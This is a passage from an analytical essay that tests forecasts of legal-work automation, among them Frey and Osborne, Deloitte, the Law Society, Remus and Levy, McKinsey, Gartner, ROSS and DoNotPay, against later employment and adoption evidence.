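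Coelli and Borland, two Australian economists, found a problem in the question the researchers answered, which required them to assume that the data was available, although collecting information is a large part of many jobs. Of the thirteen non-routine office and professional occupations labeled automatable, twelve rated average or above for the importance of getting information. Paralegals gather the facts of a case, so the researchers had to assume that some of the work they were assessing was already done.

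Coelli and Borland also point out that Frey and Osborne chose the nine ratings from 246 in the database with little explanation. Writing and complex problem-solving were among those left out. None of the nine measures how much of a job consists of reading, reasoning or writing, a strange gap in a forecast about legal work. Lawyers' probability of automation was low, at 3.5%, mostly because they need to negotiate, persuade and come up with ideas.

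The 47% depends heavily on the probability cutoff for high risk. Coelli and Borland calculated that a cutoff of 50% would have put 64% of American jobs in that group, and a cutoff of 90% would have put 31% in it. At 95%, the share falls to 17% and the group no longer includes paralegals.

### Employment since 2013

If the probabilities had been forecasts of headcount, the one for paralegals would look very poor so far, because the number of American paralegals has grown strongly. The number of lawyers has also grown, as their low probability would suggest.

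One occupation is weak evidence, so Coelli and Borland compared all the probabilities with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They found a clearer difference when they used the full range of probabilities, with growth about 6.6 percentage points lower at a probability of 100% than at zero. But most of that difference disappeared once they allowed for an older and simpler classification of work as routine or non-routine and manual or mental.

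That older distinction would have been more useful to a legal forecaster. Routine mental work, which here means office and sales jobs, grew by only about 1%, while the other groups grew by 11 or 12%. A forecaster who sorted legal occupations this way in 2013 would have put legal secretaries in the slow-growing group and paralegals and lawyers together in a fast-growing one. Of these three occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects only legal secretaries to shrink.

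Later evidence fits Frey and Osborne's ranking a little better. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that high- and medium-risk occupations had weaker employment than low-risk ones between 2019 and 2024, though wages rose in every group. Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, found that employment from 2010 to 2023 strongly supported the Bureau's projections of gradual change over the idea of mass job loss. For paralegals, though, even the Bureau's projections were too low.

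Frey and Osborne were more accurate, at least in part, about what software would be able to do. They argued that legal writing would "soon be automated". Chatbots began drafting passable legal documents about nine years later, and the drafts have improved greatly since. Their prediction is consistent with the low probability they gave lawyers, because they counted an occupation as automatable only if computers could do all of it.

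Frey and Osborne greatly underestimated how well machines would converse. They noted that chat programs had so far failed to pass for human even in exchanges "reduced to pure text", and thought machines unlikely to replace people in jobs needing social or creative intelligence within a decade or two. Broady and colleagues argue that generative AI has since narrowed or removed many of these limits. In 2023 Frey still expected the obstacles from 2013 to hold back automation without major breakthroughs, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*. Lawyers still have jobs in 2026, but the case for rating their probability of automation ninety points below that of paralegals has weakened, because language models do the research and drafting that both occupations share.

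### Do whole occupations disappear?

The best-known objection came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), three economists in Mannheim commissioned by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they argued that machines replace tasks, and that people with the same job title do different things. They re-estimated the risk worker by worker, using an international survey in which people reported their own tasks. They estimated that 9% of American jobs were at risk, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%. Even in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk, many people did some work that was hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face.

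One paralegal may spend the week coding documents for a lawsuit while another interviews witnesses and prepares exhibits for trial, but Frey and Osborne give both the same 94% probability of computerisation.

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, objected that Mannheim's 9% estimate relied on workers' sex, education and income as well as their tasks, so that an accountant seemed safer the more he earned. They also argued that companies simplify work to suit a new machine, as farms did for the tractor. Law firms can do the same by standardizing their contracts. Coelli and Borland reject Frey and Osborne's method but also doubt the Mannheim explanation for the gap between 47% and 9%. They think most of the gap arises because the survey data sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, which blurs the differences between occupations.

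Neither figure is a reliable guide to paralegals, but the rest of Arntz and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the 9%. They warned against reading any share of "jobs at risk" as expected job losses, because cost, law and custom slow adoption, workers move to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs, partly by making firms more competitive. Frey and Osborne had conceded much of this in 2013, writing that they left out wages, regulation and political resistance and did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost.

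Five years later they went further. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," Osborne and Frey wrote, adding that it said nothing about pace.

The 2013 paper doesn't quite support Frey and Osborne. It described the probabilities as a "rough timeline", with high-probability occupations likely to be taken over by computers relatively soon, and it predicted two waves of automation separated by a slowdown. The classifier had also rated waiters automatable against the researchers' judgment, and Frey and Osborne's 2018 reply said it "was proven right" when a restaurant chain without waiters opened. If events can prove an estimate right, it is at least partly a prediction. It seems fairest to hold them to a claim about what machines could do by about 2033, and to blame others for turning it into a forecast of job losses.

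### Deloitte's 39%

The British arm of the consulting firm Deloitte worked with Frey and Osborne in 2014 on an estimate that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within ten to twenty years. In February 2016, according to Legal IT Insider's *Deloitte Insight*, Deloitte forecast that 39% of jobs in the legal sector, or 114,000, had a high chance of automation over the next twenty years. Those figures imply a sector of about 292,000 jobs and a forecast period ending around 2036.

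Deloitte's *Transformers*, a report from the same year on every sector of the British economy, explains the firm's model. Deloitte took official counts of people in each occupation, assigned each one Frey and Osborne's probability, and added up the jobs at high risk. Deloitte stated that the model left out the difficulty of introducing technology, social and political resistance, and whether a machine would cost more than a person.

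Deloitte probably reached its legal figure in much the same way. For example, in a legal sector with 180 lawyers and 120 secretaries, paralegals and clerks, all the lawyers would count as low risk because their probability is 3.5%. The other occupations all have probabilities above 70%, so 40% of the sector's jobs would count as high risk. If Deloitte used this method, its 39% reflects little more than the ratio of support staff to lawyers, and would have been much the same whatever legal software could do in 2016.

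Deloitte's estimates of past changes were more encouraging. It estimated that technology had already contributed to the loss of more than 31,000 legal jobs, mostly lower-skilled ones, but that the sector had gained about 80,000 jobs overall. These figures included no evidence that the next wave of technology would reverse the pattern.

Deloitte's *Developing Legal Talent Stepping Into The Future Law Firm* (2016) made a nearer-term forecast of "a tipping point for individual firms" by around 2020 and more radical changes as 2025 approached. Legal Futures' *Law firms that fail to change “no longer sustainable” after 2020* reported the warning for firms that did not prepare and a forecast that the profession would be "radically different in 10 years".

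Deloitte's tipping point is too vague to judge, because Deloitte never said what would have to happen to a firm for it to count as having tipped. The ten years ended in February 2026. Lawyers had powerful new software by then, but by Susskind's account elite firms hoped to keep their old structure. Deloitte's forecast that law firms would have fewer traditional lawyers was more specific, and the growth in the number of English and Welsh solicitors counts against it.

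### How 2036 became 2020

Legal IT Insider dropped the "high chance" from Deloitte's forecast almost as soon as it was published, with a headline that said over 100,000 legal roles were "to be automated". In a later *Comment*, from March 2016, it complained that the 39% figure appeared only in a diagram on page four, which many readers found unclear.

Other outlets reported automated jobs as lost jobs. Legal Business' *Robot law* said automation was likely to cut legal jobs by 39%. Canadian Lawyer's *Associate-level work to be automated* (2016) said Deloitte forecast "the elimination of 39 per cent of all legal sector jobs", and suggested that many of the findings would apply in other countries. Deloitte was not much more careful in a later publication on legal technology, which described the 114,000 jobs as "likely to be automated".

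The date was the next detail to change. In April 2017 *Driving change in the legal services sector*, a report by Knight Frank, a property firm that wanted law firms to think about their offices, said that Deloitte estimated 114,000 legal jobs "could be redundant by 2020". The error probably came from merging the twenty-year figure with the 2020 tipping point. It shortened the forecast by about sixteen years, leaving roughly three years for two in five legal workers to lose their jobs.

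Knight Frank set this beside an estimate from the Warwick Institute for Employment Research that legal services would need 25,000 more staff between 2015 and 2020, partly because cheaper services would bring in more clients. Knight Frank thought the truth probably lay in between. The midpoint was a loss of about 45,000 jobs, and no such loss occurred. Anyone who knew the forecast only from Knight Frank's version would reasonably have concluded in 2020 that Deloitte had been badly wrong, although Deloitte had never given that date.

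Each of these changes made the forecast easier to understand and more alarming, and most also made it easier to check. Jobs with a high chance of automation are hard to count, but anyone can use an employment table to check whether a 39% cut happened by 2020. The retold forecast was therefore false in a way the original was not.

### The Law Society's forecasts and British headcounts

The Law Society of England and Wales forecast employment directly. In 2017 it forecast that by 2038 automation would leave the legal sector with 67,000 fewer full-time jobs than it would otherwise have had. In 2019 it forecast that total employment would fall 4% from 321,000 between 2017 and 2027, and that the number of legal secretaries would fall by two-thirds.

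| Forecast | Due date | Change in British legal jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Warwick, as Knight Frank reported it | 2020 | 25,000 more staff needed |
| Law Society, 2019 | 2027 | About 13,000 fewer |
| Deloitte, 2016 | About 2036 | 114,000 at high risk of automation |
| Law Society, 2017 | 2038 | 67,000 fewer full-time jobs than otherwise |

The Law Society's 2017 forecast will be hard to check even in 2038, because that requires agreeing with the Law Society on how many jobs the sector would have had without further automation. If that number were 400,000, a total of 333,000 would make the forecast correct, even though that is more jobs than the sector had in 2017.

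The 2019 forecast is much easier to check, because it gives a starting count, a percentage and a year. It implies about 308,000 jobs in 2027. So far, the number of solicitors licensed to practice in England and Wales has instead risen, from about 140,000 in 2017 to more than 160,000 by the mid-2020s. Estimates of total employment in British legal services in the early 2020s were also above the forecast's starting count of 321,000, though they did not all cover the same employers.

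Some solicitors work for companies or public bodies outside the legal sector. But if most of the 20,000 or so additional solicitors joined law firms, other legal jobs would have to fall by around 30,000 for the total to drop as forecast, which would take a very steep decline in support staff. The Law Society's forecast total therefore looks too low with about a year to go, although a sharp fall in hiring could still bring the actual figure closer.

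The forecast for legal secretaries is more likely to be right, at least about direction. According to Canadian Lawyer's account of Deloitte's figures, Britain had lost about 30,000 legal secretarial jobs in the fifteen years before 2016. But a two-thirds fall in ten years is a bold forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects US legal secretary jobs to decline by about 6% over the decade from 2024. Differences between the two countries are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, so one of the two forecasts is probably badly wrong.

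### Patent attorneys and judicial scriveners in Japan

In 2015 the Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese consulting firm, worked with Frey and Osborne to apply their method to about 600 occupations in Japan. Japan divides legal work among several licensed professions. Patent attorneys apply for patents and trademarks, while judicial scriveners mainly register property and companies. Nomura rated both professions as highly automatable and lawyers as very hard to automate.

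Both professions had more registered members in the early 2020s than in 2015, though Nomura's forecast, read most generously, extends to about 2035.

In the United States, patent attorneys are lawyers, so official statistics count them under "lawyers" and Frey and Osborne's 3.5% covers them. In Japan, people who do broadly similar work belong to a separate occupation, which the same method puts near the top of the risk list. The results differ because of whether statisticians group people who draft patents with those who argue in court, not because patent-drafting software is better in Japan.

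## Forecasts built from lawyers' hours: Remus and Levy, and McKinsey

Dana Remus, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, and Frank Levy, an economist at MIT, based their forecast on the hours that lawyers billed to clients. Unlike Frey and Osborne's forecast, theirs did not depend on how statisticians group occupations. They posted a draft in December 2015 and published it after minor revisions, according to Murphy. *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017) estimated that the software of the time could remove about 13% of lawyers' hours at large firms. It was probably the most careful forecast of legal work that decade, but it misjudged which tasks were safe from automation.

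### The billing records

Sky Analytics, a firm that monitors legal bills for corporate clients, gave Remus and Levy anonymized invoices from 2012 to early 2015. The 2014 invoices totaled $2.31 billion. Law firms label their time with 114 standard billing codes, which Remus and Levy merged into thirteen kinds of task.

They also interviewed computer scientists, software developers and lawyers over eighteen months, then judged how far current and near-term software could replace lawyers at each task. They looked for structure in the tasks. Searching a database for one judge's opinions follows clear rules. Software can learn to sort documents for a lawsuit without such rules, by finding the pattern in lawyers' decisions. Interviewing a witness has neither clear rules nor a pattern to learn, because nobody can foresee what the witness will say. They rated the effect on lawyers' hours as strong,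 moderate or light, and admitted that these were "eyeball" classifications.

Remus and Levy assigned each rating a percentage cut in hours. For a strong effect they chose 85%, deliberately high so as not to underestimate automation. The 19% for a moderate effect comes from a large bank, where digital images of checks helped 470 employees handle the problem checks that had once taken 650. Remus and Levy credited two-thirds of this 28% cut to the images and the rest to a reorganization. The 5% for a light effect comes from a study of electronic records in 42 medical practices.

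The table shows the pooled figures for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. The last column multiplies each share by its cut.

| Task | Share of hours | Effect | Assumed cut | Percentage points off total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 4.1% | Strong | 85% | 3.5 |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | Moderate | 19% | 5.4 |
| Document drafting (contracts, wills) | 5.0% | Moderate | 19% | 1.0 |
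| Case administration | 3.7% | Moderate | 19% | 0.7 |
| Due diligence (checking a company before a deal) | 2.0% | Moderate | 19% | 0.4 |
| Legal research | 0.5% | Moderate | 19% | 0.1 |
| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | Light | 5% | 0.7 |
| Legal writing (briefs, memos) | 11.4% | Light | 5% | 0.6 |
| Advising clients | 9.3% | Light | 5% | 0.5 |
| Fact investigation | 9.2% | Light | 5% | 0.5 |
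| Other communications | 8.8% | Light | 5% | 0.4 |
| Negotiation | 3.0% | Light | 5% | 0.2 |
| Document management | 0.4% | Light | 5% | 0.0 |

Grouping the tasks by rating gives the total:

*cut in hours = (4.1% × 0.85) + (39.7% × 0.19) + (56.0% × 0.05) = 13.8%*

Remus and Levy reported 13%, presumably because they used only the 2014 hours. That is how much lawyers' hours would fall if every firm adopted all the software at once. Because law firms are slow to buy technology, Remus and Levy spread the reduction over five years, or about 2.5% a year. They also assumed that the amount of legal work would stay the same and that the software had not already reduced anyone's hours.

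Legal analysis accounts for more of the total than document review, the task whose automation had frightened lawyers. Two-fifths of the headline result comes from applying a figure from check processing to legal analysis, the largest and vaguest category of lawyers' work.

The invoices have weaknesses too. They show lawyers spending only 0.5% of their time on research, which hardly anyone believes. One interviewee explained that clients dislike paying for research, so the lawyers who prepare the bills move the time to other codes. Hours moved to legal analysis don't affect the estimate, because both tasks have the same rating, but hours moved to legal writing make it too low. The data also leave out solo lawyers, who made up about 40% of the profession, and contract reviewers. Remus and Levy conceded that their estimate would be too low if solo lawyers did a lot of routine work that online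 templates could replace.

Remus and Levy found no strong link between how easily software could do a task and how junior the lawyers doing it were. Associates in their first two years spent 8.5% of their hours on document review, against 1.1% for partners, but they also spent twice as large a share as partners on fact investigation, which software could do little of. If software cut the time spent on each task by the same proportion for both groups, the newest associates would lose about 17% of their hours and partners about 12%. That gap is much smaller than the headlines about document review implied.

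### McKinsey's 23% and 69%

The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that technology could automate 23% of lawyers' time and 69% of paralegals'. The reporter Steve Lohr quoted the figure for lawyers alongside McKinsey's January 2017 report on automation, but the estimates are older. On January 8, 2016, the blog post *Automation potential and wages for US jobs* pointed readers to McKinsey's figures for more than 750 occupations.

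Chui, Manyika and Miremadi (2015) explained McKinsey's method in *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*. Researchers listed which of 18 human capabilities, from fine motor skills to understanding language, were required for each of about 2,000 work activities from O*NET. They then judged whether existing technology had those capabilities. According to the consultant Peter Nussey, who compared the two studies in *How much of what lawyers do can be automated?*, twelve of the activities were legal, including preparing legal documents, advising clients and arbitrating disputes. He noted that McKinsey had not published its ratings for each activity, so readers could not tell which ones made up the 23%.

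| | Remus and Levy | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | Hours saved if firms adopt the software and the amount of work stays the same | Share of time spent on activities that technology could take over |
| Whose time | Lawyers at firms with corporate clients | Everyone in the occupation |
| Where the tasks come from | Invoices | O*NET |
| Which technology | Current and near-term legal software | Anything already shown to work, even in a research project |
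| Lawyers | 13% | 23% |
| Paralegals | No estimate | 69% |

A difference in definition alone can produce a larger gap than the one between the 13% and the 23%. Axios gave those figures within a few sentences of each other, which makes them easy to misread as two answers to one question. In Remus and Levy's data, counting all the time spent on tasks with a strong or moderate rating gives nearly 44% of lawyers' hours. Counting the time that software would save across all tasks gives 13% or 14%, from the same invoices and ratings.

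McKinsey's figures are estimates of technical potential, so the 69% for paralegals, like Frey and Osborne's 94%, was not a forecast of job losses. Chui and his colleagues thought technology could completely automate fewer than 5% of occupations. They expected companies to redefine most jobs but had no firm view on how fast this would happen.

### Hours and headcount since then

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of American lawyers rose by about 18% between 2010 and 2023, or 1.3% a year, and the number of paralegals rose faster.

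This doesn't refute Remus and Levy, because they estimated how many hours a fixed amount of legal work would take. They had some reason to hold the amount fixed, since billable hours at the largest American firms had barely grown since 2010. But they called the assumption unrealistic in the long run and calculated that legal work would have to grow by at least 2.5% a year to offset the software. Either legal work grew about that fast or the software saved less time than they expected, and we can't tell which from headcounts. The headcounts do make a large fall in total hours very unlikely. The average lawyer would have had to work about a quarter less for total hours to drop by 13% between 2010 and 2023.

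Some readers mistook Remus and Levy's calculation for a measurement. The Global Legal Post's *Legal automation is more of a perception than reality, research claims* reported that demand for lawyers' hours "was only decreasing by 2.5 per cent per year". Remus and Levy's wording encouraged this mistake, because they stated the estimate in the present tense.

Remus and Levy's supposedly reassuring forecast of 2.5% a year had lawyers' productivity growing much faster than other workers'. They pointed out that productivity across American business had grown by slightly less than 1.5% a year over the previous decade. Still, a recession can do more damage in less time, as in 2009, when the 250 largest law firms laid off about 4% of their lawyers.

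Remus and Levy were right that automating a task seldom eliminates the job. In a remark to the New York Times that Harvard Medical School reprinted, Levy rejected the popular view that once a machine does one piece of the work "the rest of the job is toast". Remus and Levy also explained why the savings might vanish in some kinds of legal work. Writing a simple will takes a fairly fixed amount of effort, so faster software means fewer hours. In a lawsuit, each side's workload depends partly on the other's, and both may spend the hours they save on new arguments.

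They were also right about slow adoption. Many firms charged by the hour, partners paid for new technology out of their own profits, and many lawyers disliked anything mathematical. Five years may have been too short for adoption. In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), the Bureau's economists expected law firms to be taking up AI tools throughout the decade to 2033.

### Why the safe tasks were not safe

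Remus and Levy's biggest mistake was their rating of legal writing. Some commentators had argued that software would soon write briefs because it was already writing newspaper reports of baseball games. Remus and Levy replied that a baseball game has a fixed structure and a final score, whereas in a brief, which law applies depends on the facts, and which facts matter depends on the law. Lawyers on opposite sides can also cite the same case. They wrote that modeling this for a computer was "currently impossible" and assumed that software would cut the time spent on legal writing by only 5%.

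Language models now draft briefs and legal memos, though lawyers have to catch their errors. The models also do legal analysis, which Remus and Levy gave a moderate rating. They do it far more broadly than the programs Remus and Levy had in mind, which predicted judges' rulings or answered narrow questions. The light ratings for court appearances, negotiation and interviewing witnesses have proved more accurate.

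The mistake came from two principles that were sensible in 2015. Remus and Levy held that a computer can automate a task only if someone can model the lawyer's thinking as a set of instructions, whether written by hand or estimated from data. They also thought that machine learning works poorly in situations unlike its training examples, so developers would stick to narrow tasks. The research program Ross, built on IBM's Watson, fitted both principles. Before it could answer questions about bankruptcy law, experts had to break legal documents into passages and attach practice questions to each one.

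Language models made most of that preparation unnecessary. They learn by predicting text across a very wide range of writing, so nobody has to describe the structure of a brief or anticipate every question. They still do worse on problems unlike those in their training text, but that text covers so much that far fewer legal tasks fall outside it. Remus and Levy mentioned neural language models in a footnote, but chose to explain an older method because its logic was easier to follow. That method judges whether two texts have similar meanings by the words that tend to appear together.

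Remus and Levy knew that their analysis might miss a breakthrough. They called it "linear", limited it to roughly the next decade, and wrote that anyone predicting radical innovation had "some responsibility to explain their reasoning". That was a fair reply to people who simply invoked faster computers. But basing a forecast on current software is also a prediction that nothing important will change during the forecast period, and it needs defending as much as any other. ChatGPT appeared seven years after the draft, within the decade they had covered.

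Remus and Levy recognized that their ratings depended on the pace of development, which they wrote would depend largely on advances in natural language processing. They did not estimate what would happen if those advances came quickly. Chui and colleagues did so for the whole economy, calculating that if machines came to understand language as well as the median person, technology could automate 13% of American work activities in addition to the 45% it could already automate. (This 13% is unrelated to Remus and Levy's.) A reader in 2015 could see from this that the estimate depended on how well machines understood language, but not how much it might change for lawyers.

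McKinsey has since revised its ratings. By 2023 it expected generative AI to have some of its largest effects on professionals, according to its *Don’t ask me, AI just work here*. Think Insights' *McKinsey on Agents and Robots* summarizes a later McKinsey estimate that technology could in theory automate about 57% of American work hours, and lists lawyers among the jobs most open to AI agents. The 45% and 57% figures measure slightly different things, but the revisions show how quickly a rating of current technology can go out of date.

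Remus and Levy's total is very sensitive to such changes. Rating legal writing moderate instead of light raises the cut in hours only from 13.8% to 15.4%, but giving both legal writing and legal analysis the 85% they assumed for document review raises it to about 42%. This case is extreme, since lawyers have to check the drafts and decide what to argue, though it changes the ratings of just two of the thirteen tasks.

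So far, lawyers' own expectations are much closer to the original total. Ramanathan (2025), writing for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, reported that each lawyer expected AI to save 190 hours a year. In a 2,000-hour working year that is 9.5%, less than Remus and Levy's 13%, although the software could do much more than they thought possible. These savings are expected, not measured, and the software has improved since. But they suggest that Remus and Levy may have come close on hours because they underestimated what software would be able to do and overestimated how much of its potential law firms would use within a few years, and these errors offset each other.

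## "Robot lawyers", 2015 to 2025, and the rules on who may practice law

While Remus and Levy were sorting invoices, law firm leaders, analysts and startup founders were forecasting legal automation on much thinner evidence. Many of these forecasts have now come due, and most proved too early. The makers of ROSS and DoNotPay, the period's two best-known products, blamed legal action by others when they had to stop. If the rules on who may practice law were the obstacle, automation should have moved faster in the few places that loosened them.

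### What law firm leaders could envision

In February 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two former champions of the quiz show Jeopardy. That spring the consulting firm Altman Weil surveyed the heads of 805 American law firms with 50 or more lawyers for its *2011 Law Firms in Transition* (2011). It asked whether they could envision a legal "Watson" replacing anyone who bills time at their firm in the next five to ten years, and 240 firms answered. Altman Weil repeated the question in 2015, and the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw (2015) published the full results.

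| Whom a legal "Watson" could replace | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 35% | 47% |
| First-year associates | 23% | 35% |
| Second- and third-year associates | 14% | 19% |
| Fourth- to sixth-year associates | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Service partners, who mainly do work that other partners bring in | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Someone, but not within 5 to 10 years | 4.5% | 38% |
| Nobody, ever | 46% | 20% |

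These expectations should have come true by 2021 and 2025. Instead, the number of American paralegals has grown, and law firms still hire new associates, though the largest firms hired fewer from the class of 2025.

Grading the answers as forecasts is a little unfair. Vault pointed out that leaders were asked only what they could "envision", and people can envision things they think unlikely. The ABA Journal nevertheless reported the 2011 answers as what leaders "believed" software could do. The most alarming figure, that two-thirds of firms with over 1,000 lawyers could envision replacing paralegals, was based on only six firms, four of which said they could.

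The leaders who answered "never" have been right about jobs so far, but any who thought a machine could never do a first-year associate's research and drafting were proved wrong within about twelve years.

### Gartner's forecasts for legal departments

Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, included numbers and dates in its forecasts. Gartner (2019) predicted that by 2023 "lawbots" would handle a quarter of the requests employees send to their company's lawyers. (The press release is dated January 2019 but promotes the report *Predicts 2020*, so the release probably came out a year later.) Gartner (2021) added forecasts for 2024 and 2025. *Some New Technologies That Might Continue the Flattening*, a blog post by Stremen (2022), reposted another Gartner forecast, about big deals such as mergers.

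| Gartner's forecast | Due date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots handle a quarter of internal legal requests | 2023 | Nobody has counted, but very unlikely |
| A third of legal departments have a dedicated technology expert | 2023 | Unclear |
| Nonlawyers replace 20% of generalist lawyers | 2024 | Wrong |
| Departments automate half of the legal work on major transactions | 2024 | Nobody has counted, but very unlikely |
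| Technology takes about 12% of in-house budgets | 2025 | Wrong |

The best check is the Association of Corporate Counsel's *2025 ACC Law Department Management Benchmarking Report*, which covers 395 legal departments. Lawyers made up 66% of their staff in 2021 and 67% in 2025. About four-fifths of the lawyers in an average department were generalists, meaning they did not spend most of their time on lawsuits or intellectual property. If nonlawyers had replaced a fifth of those generalists, lawyers' share of staff would have fallen to about 55%.

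Gartner forecast that technology's share of in-house legal budgets would triple from 3.9% in 2020 to about 12% in 2025. The share had risen from 2.6% to 3.9% in the previous three years, and five more years at that pace would have brought it to less than 8%. In 2025 the typical department in the Association of Corporate Counsel's survey spent 4% of its total legal budget on technology. Gartner may have meant only the money spent inside the department, but everything except pay came to 4% of that. Most of the companies surveyed were fairly small, but a sample of bigger ones would probably not support the forecast either, since the largest spent only about 2% of their legal budgets on technology.

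Gartner's analyst Zack Hutto, who had presented these forecasts and expected too much of legal departments, then underestimated the software. In Gartner (2022) he thought it unlikely that any broad, effective "off the shelf" product for automating legal work would be available within three years. ChatGPT appeared nine months later. By the spring of 2025, 52% of the departments surveyed were using AI, and vendors were selling general legal assistants built on language models. Whether these assistants were effective is arguable, and Gartner (2025) reported that legal departments were not getting the full benefit of their technology.

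### Estonia's robot judge

In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge", and the story spread widely. According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, the system would read the documents in disputes over less than €7,000 and decide who won, and the loser could appeal to a human judge.

Nearly three years later, the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the article misleading and denied that there had been such a project "or even an ambition". The ministry did plan to automate payment orders, which make up about half of Estonia's civil cases and go through a single department of one courthouse.

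That plan has largely come true. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), a creditor owed up to €8,000 applies online, and software generates an order to pay that can be enforced like a judgment. Court staff still check that the case belongs there and that the papers reached the debtor. If the debtor objects, the simplified procedure ends and people decide the dispute. Estonia had no project to have machines judge disputes, so those who cited it as proof that this was about to happen were wrong, though its courts have automated more routine work than most.

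### ROSS Intelligence

ROSS grew out of an IBM contest in which three computer science students at the University of Toronto used Watson to answer legal questions. The company launched in 2014, and a year later the global law firm Dentons was helping to train its program in bankruptcy law. When another large firm, BakerHostetler, licensed the program in 2016, news outlets called it the first artificially intelligent lawyer.

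ROSS was a search engine that took a lawyer's question in plain English and returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. It wrote no text of its own. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), ROSS learned which passages answer which questions from about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

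The memo writers had based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short statements of legal points that editors at Westlaw, the dominant research service, attach to each opinion. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, sued ROSS Intelligence over this in May 2020. In ROSS's *Announcement* (2020), published that December, the founders said the suit had scared off new investors, and the service closed at the end of January 2021. Insurance covered the legal costs, so the case continued after the closure, and ROSS accused Thomson Reuters of acting as a monopoly, as CBA National reported.

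In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute for a jury. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, he changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. The appeals court upheld his ruling on September 29, 2026, partly because ROSS had set out to compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether training AI can be fair use of copyrighted material. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

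ROSS sold to lawyers, so the rules against practicing law without a license barely affected it. A competitor's copyright claim and the cost of a long lawsuit hurt it more. ROSS might well have survived without the suit, but a better search engine was never likely to replace many associates, because someone still had to read the passages it found and write the advice.

### DoNotPay

Joshua Browder started DoNotPay in 2015 as a chatbot for contesting parking tickets in Britain. It grew into a subscription service that he advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer", and by early 2023 it had raised $28 million.

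That January Browder announced that the robot would fight a client's speeding ticket in an American courtroom. The client would wear an earpiece, and the software would listen to the hearing and tell him what to say. Fortune (2023) reported that Browder called off the plan weeks before the hearing because "State Bar prosecutors" had threatened him with six months in jail. According to the ABA Journal, he said several state bars were investigating his company but would not name the bar or official behind the threat.

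The plan also required the software to record the argument so that it could respond, but federal courts and many state courts forbid recording during hearings, according to NPR's *A robot was scheduled to argue in court* (2023). Above the Law, a legal news site, reported that DoNotPay had not told the judge about the experiment. The test never took place, so it provides no evidence about whether the software could have won.

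The rest of DoNotPay's product offers better evidence. When Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal, tested it by requesting legal documents, one included a payment plan and an interest rate she had not asked for, and the rate was lower than the law allowed her to charge. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, charged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed like a human one and had hired no lawyers to check its work. The FTC's final order of early 2025 requires the company to pay $193,000, notify its 2021–2023 subscribers, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

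Browder's claim that his software was a robot lawyer was false when he made it. The software could produce simple letters and forms, and nobody has shown that it could do much more.

### How the rules slow automation

Most US states forbid the unauthorized practice of law, which means giving legal advice or representation without a license. Courts can order offenders to stop, and in many states the offense is a crime. A program can't hold a license, so the company that sells it bears the risk. Anyone may publish general legal information, such as a book of forms. But a company risks breaking the rule when its program applies the law to one customer's facts, which is what makes the program worth buying. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer on these grounds. The state legislature soon changed the law to allow such software if it carried a clear notice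 that it was no substitute for a lawyer.

The rules on who may practice law don't stop lawyers from using software, and judges have accepted document review programs since 2012. Other obstacles matter more inside law firms.

Ownership rules are one obstacle to automating legal work. Nearly every state forbids lawyers from sharing fees with nonlawyers or letting them own part of a law firm. A firm therefore can't sell shares to outside investors to buy software that will take years to recover its cost, and its partners have to give up some of their current income to buy it. The same rule stops a software company from hiring lawyers to check its program's advice and selling the program and the review together.

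Lawyers are also liable for mistakes in their work, including those made by staff or software. A client who loses a case because of a missed deadline can sue the lawyer, and the software contract usually limits what the lawyer can recover from the vendor. Careful lawyers therefore check the software's output, which uses up some of the time it saves. This checking has become more important because language models sometimes invent court cases.

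Confidentiality gives clients a veto as well. A lawyer generally needs a client's consent before putting its secrets into a program that may learn from them, and many companies restrict AI in their instructions to outside lawyers. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the decision with a simple rule. A client allows AI on a matter if the benefit is at least as large as the expected loss from errors or leaks, which grows with the value at stake:

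*AI allowed if value of the matter ≤ benefit ÷ expected loss per dollar at stake*

If using AI would save a client $10,000 but the client expects to lose half a cent for each dollar at stake, the client will allow AI on matters worth up to $2 million. This rule is an assumption of the model, but it could explain why the most expensive work might be the last to change.

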